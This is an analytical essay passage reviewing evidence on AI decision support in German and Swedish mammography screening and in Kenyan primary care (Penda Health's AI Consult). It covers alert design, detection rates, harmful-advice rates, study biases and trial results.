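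Both estimates are probably too low, because they multiply medians rather than averages, and a few very long readings can raise an average well above the median. For normal-tagged scans, the average was 39 seconds, 2.4 times the median. At that ratio, 18 minutes would become 44. But highly suspicious scans may take longer to read even without a pause. It is also unclear whether the 99 seconds covers only the scans on which a pause appeared or all 3,959 the AI rated highly suspicious.

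The estimates also leave out the later consensus discussions and the tests on recalled women. If each of the 1,077 discussions took three radiologists two minutes, which is only a guess, they added 32 minutes of radiologists' time per cancer. The tests took more time. Of the 541 women recalled, 337 turned out not to have cancer but had to live with the worry until their results came.

Even so, the pause looks like an efficient use of reading time. Across all scans in the AI group, a reading took about 50 seconds on average. At that speed, two radiologists each reading 1,000 women's scans without AI support would need 28 hours in total. The control group's radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every five hours of reading. Nobody timed the control group, so this is a rough comparison, but the gap between five hours per cancer and less than one is large enough that even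 a sizeable error would not close it.

The pause does well on two parts of the first section's rule for when to interrupt, since the chance of a real cancer was at least 9% and it took a minute or two. The harm avoided is harder to judge. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct, compared with 19% of the AI group's other cancers. Some DCIS becomes invasive and some never would, so detecting it can spare a woman a dangerous cancer or lead to treatment she did not need.

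### Cancers found, women recalled and scans tagged as normal

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pause may account for most of the extra cancers, since 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000. DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

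Radiologists also read the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 of these to consensus conferences, which recalled 1,905 women, and tests found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 women recalled. If both radiologists took the average 39 seconds per scan, each of these cancers took about 168 hours of reading to find, compared with less than an hour for a cancer found through the pause.

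A "normal" tag could also make radiologists less careful. The control group's radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI rated as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, while the AI group's radiologists found 20, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. Automation bias could explain the gap, but the AI group's radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged scans (1.2%, against 1.1% in the control group), which doesn't suggest inattention. With so few cancers, the difference in detection could also be due to chance.

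Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, the recall rate would have been 15% lower and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining scans exactly as they did in the study. They might instead concentrate better on a shorter list, or tire sooner because it contained no easy scans.

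### Weak points of the German study

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each scan whether to use the AI-supported software or their usual software. Some looked at the tags in the worklist, read the "normal" scans with AI support and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the two programs did not display each other's annotations properly, which was awkward at consensus conferences, and because for part of the study the AI-supported software could not enlarge all four images of a scan at once.

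As a result, the control group received more than its share of suspicious scans, so its radiologists would have found more cancers even if the AI made no difference. Small differences in use can matter a great deal. In an illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, a gap in use of 61.7% against 66.8% produces a 13.6% difference in detection when the true difference is zero. The researchers had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. The adjusted results differ considerably from the raw ones:

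| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group's radiologists found slightly more cancers but recalled many more women. After adjustment, they found clearly more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment accounts for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI tagged it as normal, and gives the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The method is sensible, and the researchers chose it after testing several on simulated data. But the claim that AI support found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment being right.

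The researchers also applied their method to an imaginary intervention that could have no effect. The estimated difference was close to zero, at 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. The adjustment also treats all scans without a normal tag alike. Among those scans, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. Unless that difference came from which radiologists used the software, it would slightly favour the AI group.

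Radiologists who switched software also avoided the pause, whether or not they meant to. The control group included 3,140 highly suspicious scans on which no pause could appear. If the pause had appeared on those scans and led to diagnoses at the same rate as in the AI group, radiologists would have diagnosed about 160 more cancers. Radiologists do not seem to have switched software in response to the pause, since the researchers excluded only one scan because a radiologist had seen the pause and then reported the scan in the other software.

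Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and helped to design it, collect and interpret the data and write the article. Three of the authors are Vara employees with stock options, and five others are radiologists who took part in the study and are Vara's customers. The team has published the anonymised data and the analysis code, so independent statisticians can test the adjustment.

### One reader or two in Sweden

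Sweden's MASAI trial avoided this selection problem by assigning women at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and early results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four screening sites assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Before each session, the 16 radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read.

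An AI system called Transpara scored each scan in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it:

| AI score | Radiologists | Help and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low risk) | One | The score only |
| 8 to 9 (intermediate risk) | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high risk) | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
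| Top of the high-risk tier (9.8 and above) | Two | As for high risk, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |
| No score | Two | None |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The AI gave no score for 0.7% of scans, mostly because of software faults. These scans got standard double reading, so a technical failure led to more human checking.

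The developers had set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would fall into each of the ten groups, but only 7.2% of the Swedish scans scored 10, so fewer women had a second reader than expected. At 10%, radiologists would have made about 1,500 more readings, a small difference in this trial. The mismatch has mattered more elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the thresholds needed recalibrating. Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem.

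These are the main results, including the interval cancers that came to light over the following two years:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
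| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. They recalled 83 more women, with almost no increase in false alarms. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive, a much larger share than in PRAIM.

The trial counted readings and did not time them. If a Swedish reading took about 50 seconds, as in the German study, radiologists saved around 670 hours. The true saving could be smaller, because a radiologist reading alone may take more care, and checking the AI's marks takes time.

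Radiologists found more cancers even though most scans had only one reader. Removing a reader is unlikely to have caused the improvement, so it probably came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and less inclined to dismiss findings in women with high ones. They call this a "beneficial bias". It is a deliberate use of automation bias, and it helps only as long as the scores are accurate.

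The trial tested the tiers and the AI support together, so it cannot measure their separate effects. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists with AI support read every scan. Detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 6.2% to 6.6%, with no reduction in readings. The study compared these women with women screened earlier rather than with a randomised control group, but its results are consistent with AI support increasing detection and the tiers saving time.

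Despite the instruction about the highest-risk scans, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those 655 women, overriding the AI about 400 times. Hernström and colleagues credit this independence with keeping false alarms low. It probably depended on experience, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had been reading screening scans for more than five years. A single inexperienced reader might follow the AI's marks more readily, or miss more cancers on scans without marks, and would have no colleague to correct mistakes.

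### Cancers that came to light later

Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, are the most important test of the single-reader tiers because they may include cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher.

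The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that limit. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. ecancer says AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the difference as not significant. If the true figure were at the unfavourable end of the margin, AI-supported screening would lead to about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. A programme would have to weigh that possibility against the radiologists' time saved.

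Invasive interval cancers fell from 89 to 75, large ones from 48 to 38 and aggressive subtypes from 59 to 43. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and do not claim that they rule out chance. The decreases are encouraging because single reading could have led to increases instead.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI-supported group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening.

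Counting interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in randomly assigned groups of this size. Standard screening would probably have found some of the 65 additional cancers at the next visit, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm. If early detection explains most of the difference, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group at the next round. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told ecancer that studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness are still needed.

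Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised the trial's size and random assignment in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but noted that it covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

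### What radiologists think of these arrangements

Neither set of results shows whether radiologists liked the arrangement. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, when MASAI was under way but had not yet published results. Of the 105 members of the national society for breast imaging, 47 replied. About 81% of respondents felt positive or somewhat positive about AI in screening, and those who struggled to find time to read scans tended to be more positive.

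They disagreed about how to use it:

| Preferred use of AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|
| Replace one of the two readers | 21 |
| Add AI to two human readers | 14 |
| Sort scans by risk (triage) | 6 |
| Not at all | 4 |
| Read scans without a radiologist | 2 |

Only six respondents chose triage, the option closest to MASAI's tiers, while 14 chose to add AI to double reading, which is closer to PRAIM. However, a majority chose either triage or replacing one reader, so most were willing to have a single radiologist read at least some scans. The question allowed only one answer, and some respondents commented that they would like a combination, which is what MASAI offered. The survey is a rough guide at best, because it had only 47 replies and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

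One radiologist complained that rechecking harmless findings marked by the AI "made the work slower and disrupted the work pace". PRAIM's safety net limits such interruptions by marking only the most suspicious scans, and only when the radiologist has called them normal. A system that marked every possible abnormality would probably cause much more resentment, even if it found a few more cancers.

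Another respondent worried about the legal position of a radiologist who dismisses an AI finding that later turns out to be cancer. PRAIM's pause could add to that worry, because the software logs each rejected suggestion and the radiologist has seen exactly where the AI found something suspicious. Some radiologists may have accepted suggestions they doubted because it was safer to let the consensus conference decide. If so, the 48% acceptance rate partly reflects caution about blame. When asked who is responsible for assessments made with AI support, 66% of respondents said the radiologist bears a high or somewhat high degree of responsibility.

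Others feared that radiologists would lose skill if they saw fewer healthy breasts, since they learn what is abnormal by comparing it with what is normal. MASAI's tiers reduce this practice by nearly half, while PRAIM's pause does not reduce it. Some radiologists also expected harder working days. One respondent pointed out that the alternative to the quiet work of reading scans is a clinic full of worried patients who need ultrasounds and biopsies.

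In PRAIM, radiologists used the AI-supported software for about 40% of all readings. This shows that a safety net may not run on many of the scans it was built for when staff find other software more convenient. The figure does not measure how much radiologists liked the safety net's pause, because their choice of software also depended on the zoom function and on what their colleagues used.

*Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* cites a British survey in which women of screening age gave most support to AI as a reading aid or as a replacement for one reader, and least to AI as a triage tool. In MASAI, most women in the AI-supported group had their scans read by one radiologist with AI, which is close to what the British women preferred, but they were assigned a single radiologist through AI triage. A programme that adopts these tiers will have to explain why some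 women get a second radiologist and others do not.

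## A three-colour alert system in Kenyan primary care

The German screening software interrupted radiologists about once in 165 readings. AI Consult, which checks consultations at a chain of Kenyan clinics, initially found something serious enough to interrupt the clinician in nearly half of visits. It also covers much more than the alerts described so far, with comments on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment of almost any patient.

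Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs the 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They are open day and night and receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda first tried reminders based on fixed rules (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Along with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions, whereas a large language model can comment on anything a clinician types.

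### When clinicians had to ask for advice

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians got advice only if they pressed a button in the patient's record. They could ask for a long consultation, a short summary, a management plan or, from September, an assessment of their notes. The program sent the record, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the reply.

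In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians pressed the button in 56,050 of 258,106 patient episodes (21.7%) over eight months, with monthly use rising from 4% to 47%. Clinicians chose the short summary in 61% of requests. They rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

The researchers also gathered the views of 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Most valued the advice, but some used it only for difficult cases or to confirm a decision they had already made. Seven had at first feared the tool would replace them or had doubted its value. Nine thought it lengthened consultations, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague. Four said it misidentified medicines, and one of them said it had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.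 Slow internet also delayed the replies.

A clinician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so Obong'o and colleagues recommended alternatives to waiting for clinicians to ask.

Even when clinicians asked the AI for advice, they often left their notes unchanged. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. In 62% of the records, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice. In 420 cases they went ahead with a plan that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, although the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of those.

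The reviewers judged that 115 of the replies (7.8%) contained actively harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine. They rated the safety concern as major in 37 cases and minor in 78. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), but the AI's advice led them to reduce only 22% of the risks in their own notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

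Clinicians appeared to accept bad advice more readily than good advice, but inertia alone could explain much of the gap, since they changed nothing in most cases. When the team rechecked the major cases, most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changes nothing in such a case appears to have followed harmful advice, while benefiting from good advice usually requires a change. Many of the major cases were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer contributed ten of the 37.

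The 7.8% figure also comes only from the long consultations, which made up 15% of requests. It differs from the result of an earlier check by Penda's own quality team, which found no harmful replies among 99. At a rate of 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000, so the two teams probably applied different standards, unless they checked very different kinds of reply.

Some errors came from the model's lack of local knowledge. It expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

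### From the typed note to the coloured alert

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a request. Each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another, the program sends the model everything in the record so far. The fields are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The model replies with a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

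| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, unless she chooses to open it |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before going on |

A red alert is a soft stop, so the clinician can acknowledge it without changing the record. If she changes the record, the program checks it again and may return a different colour.

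OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia. The clinician then added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis so that the patient could be treated for that too.

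AI Consult produces no numerical risk score, so Penda set the thresholds in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each record. The prompt defines the red, yellow and green categories and gives examples of each. Missing vital signs, for instance, had to trigger a red, because a clinician cannot choose tests or reach a diagnosis safely without them. The prompt also summarises Kenyan guidelines and describes how Penda's clinics work.

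The prompt allows a problem to be red either because it would do serious harm or because harm is likely. Considering both severity and likelihood avoids the mistake of relying on only one, but it makes the threshold harder to inspect. Nobody can tell from the wording how likely an error has to be before the program interrupts, so Penda had to find out by trying it on real consultations.

### Faults that appeared in use

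In early tests, the program called the model only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda moved the check earlier, to when the clinician leaves a field.

That change caused a new fault. If a red alert about an earlier entry arrived while a clinician was still writing her notes, she had to click outside the notes to acknowledge it. The program treated that click as a sign that she had finished, checked the incomplete notes and produced another red alert. This could happen several times while she was trying to finish one sentence. Engineers fixed the fault by making the program ignore clicks that only acknowledged an alert.

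The system also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues accept that the model's requests were not unreasonable, but to meet them all, clinicians would have had to document far more than they normally did. Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also had to stop the model from requesting tests that the clinics could not do. OpenAI reports that Penda had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children as well, because it does not routinely take them.

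The first design had only the red pop-up. Testing showed that many useful suggestions were not urgent enough to justify a pop-up, so Penda added the yellow bell. Clinicians also lost time waiting when nothing was wrong, because a blank screen could mean either that the record was fine or that an alert was still on its way. Penda added the green tick to show that they could continue.

Penda's staff found some faults only by sitting with clinicians in every clinic. When many clinicians used the program at once, replies took much longer than in testing, and advice often came too late to use. Engineers rebuilt the program so that the average reply took less than three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. No alert could help at that point, so managers coached these clinicians to type during the consultation, which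 for some was a major change in how they worked.

### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In all, 57 clinicians had AI Consult. For the other 49, it ran in shadow mode, logging its colours without showing them.

Penda's managers monitored the response to alerts with a measure they called "left in red", the share of visits in which the model's last rating of at least one part of the record was red. A visit could be left in red because the clinician had not seen the alert, had not read it or had disagreed with it.

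In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve the problem than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and considered most of them sound.

From March, Penda tried to change how clinicians responded. At each clinic, a respected colleague explained how to use the tool and gave weekly coaching. Training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers sent each clinician with AI Consult their own left-in-red rate and their ranking against colleagues, and praised the clinicians and clinics that did well. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking.

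The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. The software repairs, coaching and peer comparison took effect at around the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. The alerts had little effect on their own in the first month, but for part of that month they were slow and did not always appear.

The clinicians' responses varied. The rate for the clinician at the tenth percentile (among the best) had fallen from 20% to zero by the end. At the 90th percentile, it worsened again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had generally lost interest.

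Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer initial red alerts. The share of visits in which the first verdict on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the shadow group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda had changed the prompt during the first month, which could have reduced red alerts, but that should have affected both groups. More likely, clinicians learned what would trigger a red alert.

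The shadow group also shows that some red alerts clear without anyone seeing them. About 47% of its visits started red and about 40% ended red, so roughly one in six cleared, presumably because the clinician went on to complete the record. Without a shadow group, a clinic would have credited its alerts with all the reds that disappeared. In the other group, 35% of visits started red. If the same proportion had cleared unaided, about 29% would have ended red, but the actual figure was 20%. On this rough calculation, about half of the 20-point gap between the groups in visits ending red came from clinicians triggering fewer reds and half from their response to the alerts. A visit can also start without a red and end with one, so the starting and ending rates do not cover exactly the same visits.

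Ranking clinicians by how many red alerts they leave unresolved carries risks. The model has access only to the record, so a clinician could clear a red alert by typing that she had examined the chest when she had not. Nobody has reported this at Penda. Some red alerts are also wrong, and a clinician whose managers track her unresolved alerts may follow those too.

### Errors and consultation time

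To find out whether care had improved, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They used a five-point scale for each part of the visit, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results after the first month, with error rates worked out from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error:

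| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | About 28% | About 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | About 35% | About 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | About 57% | About 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the first group as 20,859, which matches the reported total, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The difference is too small to matter.

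In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues take the later improvement as evidence that coaching worked. Coaching probably helped, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in testing errors was slightly larger in the first month than afterwards.

More than half of all treatment plans counted as errors. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline increases the absolute number of errors avoided, though it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the relative reduction. The study estimates that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year at Penda, which assumes that more than 200,000 visits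 a year would otherwise contain one.

When two of the doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They were also rating written records, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

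OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and chose the doctors who rated the records. Several authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far those interests could have shaped the results, but independent confirmation was desirable.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. If the tool caused the whole difference, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though that time also helped them avoid errors in the other categories. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add up to nearly 23,000 hours, or the work of about 11 full-time clinicians. The extra time was greatest in visits with many AI checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the feedback.

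In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer these calls. Patients' behaviour is also hard to use as a measure of quality. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely than other patients to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the treatment they wanted.

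### Whether red is selective

At the end of the study, 35% of visits still started with a red alert on some part of the record. A clinician seeing patients one after another at the median pace would have such a visit more than once an hour. By comparison, the TREWS sepsis system raised an alert in 6.7% of encounters.

The doctors' ratings make it possible to check whether red alerts were more likely than the others to point to errors. This table gives the share of visits with an error in each category, according to the model's last verdict on that category. It covers both groups:

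| Category | Last verdict red | Last verdict yellow | Last verdict green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, errors became more common from green to yellow to red. A diagnosis left in red was more than twice as likely to be wrong as one left in green. For tests, error rates were similar across the colours. The 29% figure for red is imprecise because few visits had a final red for tests, but the yellow and green figures are each accurate to within about three percentage points. A clinician could therefore learn almost nothing from a yellow alert about whether she had ordered the right tests.

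The red tier also contained a minority of the errors. The study does not report how many rated visits fell into each tier, but the margins of error suggest that roughly one treatment plan in five ended in red, more than three in five in yellow and about one in six in green. On that basis, about a quarter of treatment errors were in red and nearly two-thirds were in yellow, where clinicians were free to ignore the bell. For diagnosis, red contained about one error in six and green more than one in four.

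A yellow alert can be valuable if someone opens it. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. However, if Penda lowered the threshold so that such alerts became red, the program would interrupt clinicians on more than four in five treatment plans.

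Red alerts for treatment were only weakly selective. By the doctors' standard, 68% of treatment plans with a final red contained an error, compared with about 53% of all plans, which makes errors about 1.3 times as likely as average. Sepsis was about twelve times as likely as average in patients with a TREWS alert. That comparison is harsh on the red alerts, because when about 53% of all plans contain an error, even a perfect flag could reach only about 1.9 times the average. The doctors' disagreements would also have made real differences between the colours look smaller.

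Frequent interruptions can still be worthwhile if errors are common, as the first section's rule for pauses implies. Most red alerts that clinicians left unresolved on treatment plans were on plans the doctors considered faulty, whereas most drug and sepsis alerts in earlier sections were false alarms. However, the results by colour do not show how many of these faults were serious enough to justify interrupting a clinician, because they group together all errors the doctors rated clinically meaningful, from a missing follow-up instruction to a dangerous dose.

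The table covers the final verdicts, after clinicians had resolved some of the reds, so it cannot show what share of the original pop-ups pointed to a real problem.

### What clinicians said, and two deaths

At the end of the 2025 rollout, 36 of the 57 clinicians with AI Consult (63%) answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Of the respondents, 58% were "somewhat satisfied" and 42% were "very satisfied". Clinicians who had stopped paying attention to the alerts were probably less likely to answer, so the survey may have missed the least satisfied users.

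Clinicians' complaints were mostly about particular alerts. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Another gave a single immediate dose, and the program marked the treatment as incomplete. Others wanted fewer prompts or said that the advice kept changing as they worked. A program that rechecks the whole record after each edit can easily contradict its earlier advice.

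Clinicians could also mark each response with a thumbs up or down. They rated 12.5% of about 155,000 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the prompt, and 4% to 7% were negative in later weeks.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. In three of the seven, AI Consult had issued red or yellow alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether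 clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician ignored the alerts or never saw them.

A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died, in the group without AI Consult. The program had logged several red alerts about the need for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but clinicians could not see them in shadow mode. Penda had good reason to run a comparison group because it did not yet know whether the alerts helped. Still, a service that runs an AI system in shadow mode should expect such warnings in the log and decide beforehand whether anyone will review the most serious ones in time to act.

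In three other reports from the AI group, the program failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice created a new danger.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, a larger team began a trial at all 16 clinics whose main measure was patient outcomes. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Researchers phoned the patients three and 14 days after their visits. *Treatment failure* meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

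| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

AI Consult did not significantly reduce treatment failure. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though before adjustment there were eight more failures with AI Consult than without it. The adjustment could reverse the result because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 trial patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

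The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each measure for clinicians with AI Consult. But the trial found no improvement in specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Although some of these patient groups were small, the contrast is a reason to suspect that AI Consult improved clinicians' notes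 more than the care they gave.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Advice can be safe without being important enough to interrupt someone, so the combined 92% for the first two groups is not a positive predictive value. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong.

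Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these red-alert cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. By comparison, prescribers override about 80% of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians would probably have made some of the changes without an alert, as those in the rollout's shadow group did.

The panel judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. It found 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. So in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed the advice at least partly. Some may have corrected a prescription but skipped the recommended test. An acceptance rate that counts partial changes as successes would not show this problem.

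### Why the trial and the rollout differed

The trial's researchers wanted to know how well the tool worked in routine care, so they added no incentives and did not enforce its use. During the rollout, by contrast, Penda had coached clinicians every week and ranked them against their colleagues. If much of the rollout's benefit came from the coaching and ranking, a weaker effect in the trial would not be surprising.

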